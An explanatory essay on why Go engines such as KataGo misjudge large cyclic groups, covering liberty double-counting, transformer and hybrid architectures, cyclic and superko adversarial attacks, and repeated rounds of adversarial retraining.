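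To apply the association to a large loop, the network would have to detect that the loop is closed, which is hard for layers that each look at a 3-by-3 square. Double counting doesn't require the network to detect the loop, because the count goes up when the ends of the chain join. Double counting therefore seems somewhat more likely, but this argument rests on what is easy to learn, and nobody has tested how easily a network of KataGo's size learns to recognize closed loops.

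A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a network that can't detect a large loop because information spreads too slowly through its layers. This might explain why a network fails to learn a general defence, but not why closing the loop changes KataGo's evaluation in the matched positions. If the network got no information about whether the loop was closed, it should have misjudged both boards or neither.

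*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the post that started the discussion, described the error as misjudging the safety of groups that surround living groups. One reader took this to mean that KataGo wrongly considers the small interior group dead. It often does, but that could easily result from its error about the surrounding loop. If the black stones around a white group were safe, the white group would usually be dead. KataGo also correctly judged Wu's positions with an enclosed group and an open surrounding chain, which counts against the reader's explanation.

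A broader possibility is that Go programs are poor at big fights and strange shapes. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo on a difficult Go problem, lists both among the weaknesses of modern programs. This probably doesn't explain the loops, because in the matched positions the open boards are almost as strange as the closed ones and contain fights of the same size. But it could explain the large groups without loops that KataGo lost to the adversary halfway through its training, which double counting can't explain.

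## Whether the convolutional architecture is the cause

Wu's double-counting hypothesis depends on convolutional layers passing information only between neighbouring points. In early 2023, every engine known to misjudge loops was convolutional, though the closed-source Golaxy and FineArt were only probably so. Testing whether convolution was necessary for the error required a strong engine without it, which Tseng and colleagues built.

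### A weakness that many engines share

Wu found the error in several other engines by testing them by hand. Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against one of these engines, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but amateurs beat this adversary, so it should have won almost no games against strong engines that judged loops correctly.

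Not every attack carries over like this. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, with a trick involving the rule against repeating positions. That adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when the network used only four visits.

Different teams trained these engines on separate games, so a common cause is more likely than a coincidence. The engines share a convolutional architecture, but they also all learned through AlphaZero-style self-play, from games in which large loops are rare. KataGo's global pooling means it isn't purely local, yet it still fails on loops.

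### How attention moves information

The alternative that Tseng and colleagues tried is a *vision transformer*, which adapts the type of network behind large language models to images. It cuts the board into 2-by-2 squares called patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. A 19-by-19 board, padded to 20 by 20, has 100 patches. In each layer, the network computes three new lists from each patch $i$, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and combines them by *attention*:

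$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. The result $z_i$ is a weighted average of the values from the whole board, and a patch $j$ gets a large weight if its key matches the query of patch $i$. The weights in a convolution are fixed after training and cover only the immediate neighbours, whereas attention weights depend on the current board position, and a stone in one corner can affect the opposite corner after a single layer.

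This removes the distance limit, but it doesn't guarantee a correct count. A transformer could learn to give weight only to neighbouring patches, which would make it behave much like a convolutional network. It could also make the same mistake faster. Take the sixteen-stone ring with eight liberties from the previous section, and suppose that every stone adds up liberties in one direction, doubling its reach in each layer:

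$$s_{t+1}(i)=s_t(i)+s_t(i+2^t)$$

Each stone's total starts as its own liberties, $s_0(i)$. The first layer adds the total of the next stone, and the following three layers add the totals of the stones two, four and eight places further on. After four layers the total covers all sixteen stones and is correct. In the fifth layer, the stone sixteen places further on is the stone itself, so the total doubles from 8 to 16. A network can't leave out the fifth layer, because it needs that layer for open chains of up to 32 stones.

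Attention would also allow a correct method. Every stone in a chain could get the same label, such as the highest-numbered point the chain occupies, and going round a loop twice wouldn't change the label. Later layers could then count each empty point next to stones with that label exactly once. Both methods give the same answer on open chains, so training on ordinary games would hardly favour the correct one. Nobody has looked for either method inside a Go transformer.

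### Building an engine without a convolutional core

The transformer had 16 layers and about 29 million weights, compared with 47 million in KataGo's 2022 network. It kept KataGo's input features and output layers and replaced only the large convolutional part between them.

Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer engine by self-play, closely following KataGo's training method. They started with a four-layer network, then moved to eight layers and then sixteen, first training each larger network on the recorded games of the smaller ones. The training took the equivalent of 563 GPU-days, a few percent of what the 2022 network needed. The transformers played all the training games themselves, so the engine couldn't have learned the error by imitating a convolutional one. The team also left out the hand-chosen starting positions that KataGo uses in some of its training games.

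The engine needed a lot of search to play at the highest level. The team estimated its Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. On the server KGS, the engine rose to ninth place, ahead of several KataGo bots. It also played three games against professionals, described in *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website. It beat the 7-dan Yilun Yang by 12 points, then lost to the 4-dan Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a rematch, which the engine won by 4 points.

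### The transformer against cyclic attacks

The original adversary had not trained against a transformer, but it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits, close to its result against ELF OpenGo. Its games on the *Vision transformer* page include four wins by 86.5 to 130.5 points and four losses by 261.5 to 337.5. It either captured a very large group or lost almost the whole board, as it did against KataGo.

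The team then trained the adversary further against the transformer, for another 409 GPU-days. The tuned version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against opponents using up to 2,048. The adversary's training from the beginning took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, but the additional training alone took less.

The tuned adversary usually builds its trap in the centre of the board. In one game it staked out the area for the inner group at move 17, and the transformer closed its loop around that group at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally have saved the loop, but the adversary played back into the empty space and made a new group there. The loop could no longer be saved at move 283, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

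Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. This was the easiest of the attacks that Pelrine reproduced against the team's newer targets. Pelrine gave the groups around the loop plenty of liberties, so that the transformer could escape only by detecting the danger early. It resigned at move 244.

Adding a few layers to the sixteen-layer transformer probably wouldn't help. If sixteen layers were too few to analyse a loop, the transformer should have done better on small boards, where loops are shorter. But the tuned adversary still beat it on 13-by-13 boards, about as small as the 12-by-12 boards on which the original adversary could beat KataGo. The transformer also misjudged the closed loop on the hand-built 11-by-11 board. The team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

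The transformer's weakness against both adversaries appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as it got stronger. The original adversary even won more often against later versions. So although the transformer had also trained far less than KataGo, it probably wasn't vulnerable just because it hadn't learned about loops yet.

As a control, the team trained a ten-block convolutional network by self-play in the same way. The adversary tuned against the transformer was also very effective against this network, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to attention. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. This could mean that transformers are slightly more robust, but the comparison uses only one training run of each type.

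### Mixing convolution with attention

An engine can misjudge loops without a convolutional core, as the transformer does, but convolution could still make the error more likely. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan tested a mixture of the two. Their design, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with attention blocks and treats each point of the board as its own patch, rather than grouping points into 2-by-2 squares.

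Experiments on 9-by-9 boards determined the order of the blocks. Six-block networks played against four early KataGo networks with equal thinking time. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and a purely attention-based one won 39.9%. The best mixture repeated two convolutional blocks and one attention block, and won 60.8%. Starting with attention instead lowered the win rate to 43.9%, which suggests that the network benefits from processing local shapes first.

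For the full-size board, they trained two ten-block networks. One was entirely convolutional, and the other, the hybrid, had attention in three of its ten blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs on the server Tygem, because self-play would have cost too much. The hybrid did better on every test:

| Test on the 19-by-19 board | All convolution | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
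| Games won against four early KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Mean squared error on loops | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Success rate of the original cyclic adversary, starting from loop positions | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The error on loops was measured on 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had played KataGo. Each network predicted who would own the looped stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A prediction that is certain and wrong has a squared error of 2² = 4, while a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was above 3.5 in eleven of the 24 games, so it was almost certain of the wrong owner in those games. The hybrid never made an error that large, but it still didn't judge loops reliably. Its average error of 1.07 was slightly worse than predicting 0 for every stone,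 and its error was above 1 in eleven games.

In the next test, each network played 30 games against the original cyclic adversary from each of 24 starting positions that already contained a loop. The hybrid did better from all 24, so the improvement isn't due to a few favorable positions. The attack still succeeded against it in between 0 and 15 of the 30 games, depending on the position.

The adversary had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues didn't tune it against the hybrid. Tuning made a large difference against the vision transformer, so the 23.91% is weak evidence of how the hybrid would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The hybrid was also a stronger player overall, which may explain some of its better defence.

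The ladder result suggests another reason for the improvement. A ladder can run diagonally across the whole board, and whether it works may depend on a stone in the far corner. To test what the networks had learned about ladders, Ju and colleagues froze the networks and trained only a small additional output to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. The hybrid's large advantage on this test means that attention made distant information more available, which could help with large groups of any shape, not only loops. The study doesn't include pairs of positions with the loop closed and open, which would show how much of the gain is specific to loops.

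Ju and colleagues also plotted the attention weights for a position with a loop. One part of the network gave high weight only to the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, and these stones were scattered over the whole board. This is an encouraging sign that attention can collect information about life and death in one step, but it is a single example, and the weights don't show how the network reached its judgment.

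Architecture therefore seems to affect how badly a network misjudges loops. The hybrid made smaller errors than the convolutional network trained on the same games, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer stayed resistant to the original adversary up to a somewhat higher playing strength than their convolutional control. But neither attention alone nor attention combined with convolution removed the error.

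### KataGo's own transformers

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues found that transformers learned Go more slowly than convolutional networks and played worse for the same amount of computation. The best transformers no longer have these disadvantages. As late as April 2026, the KataGo project announced a very strong new convolutional network with 40 blocks and 768 channels per point. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which the project describes on its site as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. On 25 August, the project uploaded its first transformers to the public training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them.

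There seems to be no published test of these networks on loops. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no figures and doesn't mention loops.

KataGo's training data has included cyclic positions since December 2022, so a transformer trained on it might judge cyclic groups well because of the data rather than attention. A fair comparison would need a convolutional network trained on the same data to about the same strength, and a separate adversary tuned against each network.

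### Is self-play to blame?

With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely candidate. If both copies of an engine misjudge large loops, neither is likely to attack them, so the mistake can survive training, and only a different opponent would exploit it.

This is plausible, but it is an argument by elimination, and the transformer still shared KataGo's inputs, outputs and training targets. It also learned from games with few large loops. Elsewhere in the paper, the team more cautiously attributes the shared weakness to either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general.

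Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games and still misjudged loops badly, which is a problem for the self-play explanation. Human players know that loops can die, but their games rarely contain a large one that matters, so a network trained to imitate them also sees few examples. Ju and colleagues expect self-play to make their hybrid harder to attack, while Tseng and colleagues' explanation would suggest the opposite. Neither team has tested whether self-play has this effect.

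The transformer's training also suggests that the weakness comes from the games the network learns from rather than from the act of self-play. When the team moved to a larger network, the weakness first decreased because the new network's weights were random. It returned quickly while the network was still learning from its predecessor's recorded games, before it had played any of its own.

A simpler explanation is that networks learn rules of thumb that work on common positions, and neither self-play nor human games contain enough loops to correct them. The transformer's loss in the flying dagger opening fits this. Early versions of KataGo, which has a very different architecture, had the same weakness, and its developer fixed it by adding positions from that opening to the training. Neither network had learned the opening well enough from normal self-play.

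In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of such a rule: an eye is probably false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. A network of any architecture could learn this rule, which fails on the two-headed dragon, a group that lives with two apparently false eyes. But the rule doesn't explain KataGo's losses, because it would make a looped group look weaker than it is, and KataGo loses by rating its loops as too safe.

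To show that self-play is responsible, researchers would have to keep the network the same and change the training method, for example by comparing ordinary self-play, human games, and games against a varied population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues mention *policy-space response oracles*, a method that repeatedly adds a new program trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. In principle, this method could discover the cyclic attack by itself and remove the weakness through further training.

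The researchers would also need to count the large loops in each set of games. If a varied population produced a network that judged loops correctly, this might be because its opponents attacked loops, or because loops came up more often. Adding the same number of loops to the self-play games would help separate these explanations. If the self-play network then did equally well, the shortage of loops would be the main cause, and self-play would matter only because it produces so few of them. Each network would need an adversary tuned against it, since the original adversary could make a vulnerable engine look nearly safe, as it did with the transformer. All this would take a lot of computation on a full-size board, but Tseng and colleagues think 13-by-13 boards are large enough for such work.

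## What training on cyclic positions teaches the network

Every explanation of the error so far relies partly on large loops being rare in training games. A developer can test this by adding more large loops to the training data. If the network then learned a general rule, such as counting each liberty once, it should stop misjudging loops, including kinds it had never trained on. If it only corrected its estimates for positions like those added, a new adversary could look for other loops that it still misjudges.

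KataGo's developer has been doing this since December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later ran a more intensive version of the experiment.

### Loops in KataGo's self-play

At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions that copied the original cyclic adversary's strategy, according to Tseng and colleagues. As players online found other loops that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

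The network learns from how these games end. Suppose two copies of KataGo start from a position where a loop is four moves from capture. The search can read that far, so one copy captures the loop, and the value head and ownership output then train on a game in which those stones died. The next network rates similar positions as dangerous without any search. Its search can therefore find the danger earlier, because it only has to reach a position four moves before the capture. Wu expected recognition of the danger to spread backward in this way. In the LessWrong discussion, also titled *Go has been un-solved*, Wu wrote in early 2023 that predictions were still improving with each new network.

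In some sets of positions, Wu varied a looped group's liberties or eyes. Without such contrasts, the network might learn that all large loops die and waste moves defending safe ones. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the retrained networks make this mistake.

The training worked very well against the original adversary. Without search, the 2022 network had lost all 1,000 of its games, and the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack team's website. But the adversary had stopped learning and kept building the kind of loop that had worked in 2022, so these games can't show whether the network had learned about loops in general.

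### New attacks on the retrained networks

To find out, the team resumed the adversary's training, this time against the retrained networks. The adversary for the May 2023 network continued from the original cyclic adversary, and the other two continued from the May 2023 adversary.

| KataGo network | Additional training of the adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
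| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games. Each adversary had a different training schedule, so the rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't mean that KataGo was getting worse at judging loops. None of these adversaries matched the original adversary's 97% win rate against the 2022 network.

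All three adversaries still captured cyclic groups, but against the May 2023 network the loop was in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. The adversary for the December 2023 network built nearly the same interior group in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the added training had left fewer loops that worked, so this adversary had to be more exact.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The earlier drop, after loops were first added to the training data, was slower and took several hundred million training steps. What the network had already learned about loops may have helped it learn from the new examples, but the new attack was also much narrower, so there was less to learn.

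The adversary trained against the May 2024 network then won with a larger, oblong loop. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training it because games against KataGo with search were taking too much compute. It also won 35% of its games against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. The December network was therefore already vulnerable to large oblong loops, but the earlier adversary had converged on a different attack.

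Kellin Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand also suggest that KataGo had improved unevenly. In early 2023, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games with the original attack. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, reports that Pelrine failed more than 20 times to copy the narrow attack against the December 2023 network before winning at 512 visits. With the large loop, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

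KataGo may have detected some danger in that last game. At move 142 it made an eye for its loop, which was odd because the group had many ways to escape and there were still points to take elsewhere. It then let Pelrine wall the group in. At move 232 it could still have saved the loop by attacking a neighbouring group and forcing a seki, but it played elsewhere. If it made the eye in response to the threat, the network had learned that such a loop might need defending, but not how much defence it needed.

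### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo may have trained on too few loops, or too few kinds of loop. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds, starting with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

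During the defence stage, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. In the games against the adversary, KataGo trained only on its own moves, so those games supplied about a tenth of its training data. This is still a far larger share than in KataGo's official training, and it may have weakened the network's general play, since the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final retrained one at 4,096 visits.

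KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in over 95% of games with 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries were weak players. In the last round, it won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits, while its win rate with very little search (8 visits) rose only from 49% to 74%. Some of the improvement therefore still depended on search correcting errors in the network's initial evaluation.

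Each retrained network also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. This isn't evidence of a general rule, because games against all of those adversaries were still in its training data. New adversaries are a better test, and the team trained three against the final network:

| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last adversary of the nine rounds | not given | 59% | 42% |
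| New adversary, started from a version that mostly didn't use loops | 81% | 4% | not given |
| New adversary, started from the original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | not given |

The adversary in the second row, the one that used bamboo joints, never played any of the eight intermediate networks, so it could not follow KataGo's improvements step by step. It also ended up attacking loops, although its starting version mostly hadn't, so loops were apparently still one of the easiest weaknesses to find after nine rounds of defence. The adversary's total training took less than 5% of the computation used for the network it beat, where the network's share includes the training of all the earlier adversaries.

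The adversary in the last row begins each game by passing several times. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could win at once on komi by passing too, but a setting in the program prevents that. With the setting off, this attack no longer works as Black. Tseng and colleagues think that if the setting had been off during training, the adversary would have learned another cyclic attack.

More search protected the final network well against both new adversaries, which had stopped improving by the end of their training. This was an improvement on the 2022 network, which had no such protection at 4,096 visits. But the last adversary of the nine rounds still won 42% of games against the final network at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against opponents using up to 512. The network still misjudged some loops badly enough to lose despite a large search, and the new adversaries had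 not found those loops.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they were attacking, but the last adversary beat those networks too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining a method that only partly worked.

Finding each new attack also took much more compute than defending against it. The nine attack stages took 5,114 GPU-days in total, compared with 282 for the nine defence stages. The defence needed less compute because KataGo only had to learn about one adversary's loops at a time.

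### Why people find the variants equally easy

Over the nine rounds, the attacks varied mostly in the interior group. The round-one adversary kept a small living group inside the loop and got KataGo to build a loop with an eye. The round-two adversary made the interior group very large. In rounds four to six the interior group was small again, but the adversary claimed an area and let KataGo invade it, rather than letting KataGo surround an existing group. KataGo's invading stones then cut off part of the adversary's position and formed the loop around it.

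In rounds seven and eight, the interior group contained one to three kos. The last adversary also used kos for a while, then switched to a small diamond-shaped group that KataGo surrounded with a square. The position and size of the loop also changed.

To a person, the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate are all the same problem. In each, the interior group has few liberties and no good way to defend itself, so KataGo could capture it before the adversary captured the loop. The researchers expect a player who can beat one version of the attack to beat them all, and say that an amateur could find the right defence virtually every time.

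The team doesn't report a trial with amateurs, and its standard is generous to the human player because an observer who knows the whole game picks when the person takes over from KataGo. A request to step in at move 189 hints that something important is happening there, which the player would have to notice unaided in a real game. Still, the defence is basic, and it doesn't depend on whether the interior group is a diamond or contains a ko.

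In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's LessWrong post about these results, gwern described a network that learns to treat loops as dangerous in one corner at a time. The first retraining fits this description, since the next successful adversary moved its loop from the corner to the side. But a convolutional network applies the same weights at every point, so what it learns in one place should partly carry over to others. One test would be to place the same loop at different points on otherwise similar boards and compare the retrained network's estimates. If gwern is right, the estimates should be worse in places where the training positions had no loops.

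Wu's reply in the same thread gives less weight to where the loop is. Wu listed some of the ways in which cyclic fights differ:

- how large the loop is, and whether its links are solid or loose
- whether it has a big eye, a small eye or none, and whether the eye is of the two-headed-dragon kind
- whether the interior group is alive, dead or undecided
- whether the loop is racing an outside group, making its own eyes, or both
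- how many liberties each group has, and whether kos or preparatory moves affect the count
- whether there is another loop inside the loop

These features can combine in almost any way. Ten yes-or-no features would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of fight, and several of Wu's features have more than two values. Wu expects any one adversary to happen to find one or two kinds that work and then concentrate on them, because its training doesn't reward it for finding the others. This would explain why each new attack looks so specific, and why defending against it leaves others available.

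Ordinary capturing races also vary greatly, and some are hard even for professionals, but Wu thinks that self-play explores them fairly well and that too little of what the network learns from them transfers to loops. A method that counted liberties correctly on any shape would also work on loops. The network would need to learn about loops separately only if its usual method failed on them, as the double-counting explanation predicts.

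### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues' adversary that exploited the rule against repeating positions found a weakness that has nothing to do with loops. The rule, *positional superko*, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. In this toy example, KataGo is X, the adversary is O, and the top row is the edge of the board:

```
   before           gift           capture
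O  .  X  .  X   O  X  X  .  X   O  .  .  O  X
O  O  O  X  X   O  O  O  X  X   O  O  O  X  X
```

KataGo adds a stone beside its single stone on the edge, and the adversary captures both. Retaking the one stone that made the capture would restore the board on the left, so the rule forbids it. The adversary can connect on its next turn and get an eye it could not have made otherwise. If the group needed only one more eye, KataGo has brought a dead group back to life. Without the rule, KataGo could retake the stone, but the exchange would still gain it nothing.

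*Positional adversarial training* describes a game against the adversary in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by move 24. At move 206 KataGo offered two stones, which was still harmless, and it kept making similar offers. One at move 344 saved a large dead group, another followed on the opposite side of the board at move 366, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo playing without search but failed in several attempts when it used 256 and 512 visits.

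The network's input marks moves that the superko rule currently forbids, and its training games used superko rules. But Wu found that its predictions in these positions didn't change when he switched to another version of the rule. In normal games, the same shape often arises through a different order of moves, and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralizes from those cases, since the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions.

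In the gift attack, as in the loop error, a judgment that is nearly always right fails in a rare exception. This exception is much simpler, though, because it involves one small shape and takes two or three moves to play out. When gwern suggested that the attack might work by pushing the disaster beyond KataGo's search, Wu answered that it was just a short blind spot in both the policy and value heads, which is why a little more search fixes it more easily than the loop error.

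Retraining also fixed the gift attack more completely than the cyclic attack. After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero in 200 games against the May 2024 network. So KataGo's training can correct a rare mistake quickly when the examples cover most of its forms. But those 200 games were against the old adversary. The team didn't train a new one to look for other versions of the gift attack, which is the kind of test that the defences against the cyclic attack failed.

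### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest official KataGo network with a published result against an adversary trained to beat it. The project had just released a stronger and larger 28-block network, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run it without more engineering.

In the interview that Go Magic published on 23 March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on loops. He expects the network to still fail in some configurations where the loop is large enough and the other details combine in a certain way. The article adapts an older podcast, and the host says the original attack happened only "a year or two ago", so these remarks may describe networks from well before 2026.

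By mid-November 2026, the strongest reliably rated network in KataGo's public training run was one of the new transformers, with 11 blocks and 768 channels, according to KataGo's training site. Its rating can't replace a test on loops. The rating comes from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to attack each other's loops, so a network could gain hundreds of points without judging loops any better.

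The amount of training has also grown, though the share devoted to loops may have changed. Volunteers produced about 408,000 training games in one week of November 2026. If three in every thousand still started from cyclic positions, roughly 1,200 of those games did. That could be plenty for a few dozen kinds of loop, but perhaps not for thousands.

### How far the training generalizes

Wu's claim that KataGo now judges most loops correctly is compatible with an adversary winning 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Suppose a retrained network is right about 99 kinds of loop out of 100. It would score very well on a test of randomly chosen loops, but an adversary could spend its entire training finding the remaining kind and then build it in every game. The adversaries' win rates show that serious gaps remained, but they don't measure how many loops the network still misjudged.

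The training generalizes somewhat. KataGo trained on a limited set of hand-written positions, yet it learned to beat the original adversary in full games, where the surrounding stones were different every time. Later adversaries had to change their loops to win, and two of them couldn't find an attack on the network from the last of the nine rounds that still worked when the network used 4,096 visits. If the network had only memorized individual positions, none of this should have happened.

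Training on cyclic positions improved the networks' judgment of some loops but not all. If they had learned to count each liberty or eye only once, the improvement would have extended to every loop, because a correct count doesn't depend on the shape of the loop or of the group inside it. The result fits better with a set of corrections added to the old method, each covering loops that resemble the training examples. The changes in the network's later layers after this training are consistent with either explanation.

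Adding loops helped so much that their shortage seems to be part of the cause. Quantity alone wasn't enough, however. In the nine rounds, a tenth of the training data came from games against cyclic adversaries, but each adversary kept building similar loops, so the network saw many examples of only a few kinds. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of different attacks might remove the weakness completely. The resources needed to find those attacks limited their experiment.

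Researchers could test generalization more directly by training a network on many kinds of loop but excluding one, such as loops with a ko inside, and then measuring its errors on the excluded kind. They would also need a version of each position with the loop broken, to separate errors about loops from errors about kos. If the network improved as much on the excluded loops as on the others, it would have learned something close to a general rule. Repeating the test with more kinds of loop in the training would show whether variety eventually produces such a rule or whether each new kind still needs its own examples.

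## What the failure says about learned concepts

Adding loops to KataGo's training corrected many of its mistakes but didn't make it reliable on new kinds of loop. Whether this means the network never had the concept of a liberty or a living group depends on what having a concept involves, and Go researchers have no agreed test. *Challenge: know everything that the best go bot knows about go*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the claim that nobody can yet define in operational terms what it means for a Go program to know something. At least three tests are reasonable, though, and KataGo does better on some than on others.

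### Three tests of having a concept

The easiest test of whether a system has learned a concept is whether it sorts ordinary cases correctly. KataGo's network passes this test for living groups, since a program that regularly misjudged which groups survive couldn't beat professionals. The evidence for liberties is less direct because the network doesn't output a liberty count, but a program that often got liberties wrong would lose capturing races.

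Passing this test doesn't show which concept a system has. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the general point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation called *quus*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, all their answers fit both operations. Similarly, a running total along the stones could give the right number of liberties for nearly every group in KataGo's training and the wrong number for a large loop. With a network, researchers can at least test cases where the running total and the true count differ.

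A stricter test changes something irrelevant and checks that the judgment stays the same. The 2022 network fails this test on the minimal pairs, because closing the loop changes its evaluation even though nothing important in play has changed. But it passes other tests of this kind. Wu found that KataGo judged open surrounding chains correctly whether most of their liberties were outside or shared with the enclosed group.

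Closing a loop sometimes matters, however. A two-headed dragon lives only because it loops round, so a good player has to work out whether a loop matters in each position.

The hardest test is whether a system can apply the defining rule to a case it has never seen. The rule for liberties is short. The definition of a chain on a University of Alberta programming page requires only that a path of the chain's stones join any two of them, so size and shape don't matter. Someone who has just read this can find the liberties of a twenty-stone ring without having seen one before, but KataGo's network can't reliably do the equivalent.

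A network like KataGo's that followed the stones one step per layer couldn't pass this test for every possible chain. Ten full rows of 19 stones, with a single stone joining each row to the next at alternate ends, make one winding chain of 199 stones. Even the middle stone is 99 steps from either end, and the 2022 network had only about eighty layers that pass information between neighbours. But that is more than enough to follow a loop of twenty stones, so limited depth doesn't explain that error.

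The rule for living groups is harder to apply, because nobody can check mechanically whether a large unsettled group would survive good play. People look for two eyes and otherwise read ahead. It would be unfair to fault a network for failing to compute the outcome of perfect play, but in the cyclic attacks an amateur can usually find the answer with a little counting.

### Patterns without a concept

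The most sceptical view is that KataGo has stored many patterns with no general concept behind them. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, presents a similar view. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the first KataGo study, described deep networks as circuits with huge numbers of adjustable parameters. He argued that their apparently superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory" because they may fail to generalize beyond situations like those in their training.

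Russell compared the Go result to adversarial images, in which an attacker invisibly alters a few pixels to make an image classifier give whatever answer the attacker chose. The attack on KataGo is harder to dismiss as unnatural because it uses only legal moves, in a style that Russell said would give a human opponent no difficulty.

Russell is right that KataGo fails to generalize to large loops, but it does generalize to other strange positions. It generally judges the open boards in the minimal pairs correctly, even though they are almost as unusual as the closed ones, so some of what it learned from ordinary groups must carry over.

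Russell also told the senators that an "average human player" can beat these programs. This confuses attacking a loop with defending one. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its readers probably couldn't win themselves, because Kellin Pelrine, who did, is about as strong at Go as an international master is at chess. An ordinary club player has reportedly won too, but it still takes skill to get KataGo to build the loop while keeping enough of the board to win. Recognizing that the loop is in danger takes much less skill, and this is the relevant comparison for learned concepts.

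Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily, namely cyclic shapes, even after adversarial training has given the programs many examples in which these shapes decide the game. This is a fair description of how the programs play, but the evidence doesn't show that the networks lack such a representation, since nobody has probed them for loops. The 2022 network's evaluation does change when a loop closes, and so do a few of its internal channels. If the double-counting explanation is right, these changes happen without any part of the network detecting a loop as such.

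It's also not obvious that amateurs succeed by learning about cyclic shapes. A player who counts liberties correctly and looks for two eyes can judge most loops without thinking of them as a category. Only the two-headed dragon and its relatives need a separate lesson. On this view, the network lacks a sound way of judging groups in general, and loops reveal the problem. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that self-play may have taught the network a way of assessing groups that fails badly on cyclic ones.

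### A useful concept with unreliable edges

David Wu thinks the network has a useful but fuzzy concept, which it computes with heuristics that training never forced to be right in rare cases. In his interview with Go Magic, he says the network extrapolates from how ordinary groups behave, which usually works but fails in these positions.

The narrowness of the error is a good reason to think the networks learned a method rather than only a collection of patterns. Unrelated patterns should fail in scattered positions, wherever the training data was thin. But the failures that Wu examined by hand disappeared when he broke the loop and kept everything else that mattered. Four independently trained programs also misjudged loops in the same way, which looks more like one method reaching its limit than four separate sets of gaps. However, networks also misjudge some large groups without loops,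 so the method must have other limits or there must be several methods.

A "fuzzy" concept of liberties can be a useful approximation or a mistake. Expert players use an inexact idea, fighting liberties, which depends on the opponent's group and on who wins a ko. Learning the same idea would help a network predict the outcome of fights, so it would be odd to call this a defect. The error on loops is a mistake because no expert, even with a flexible notion of liberties, would count a doomed group as safe when its two ends join.

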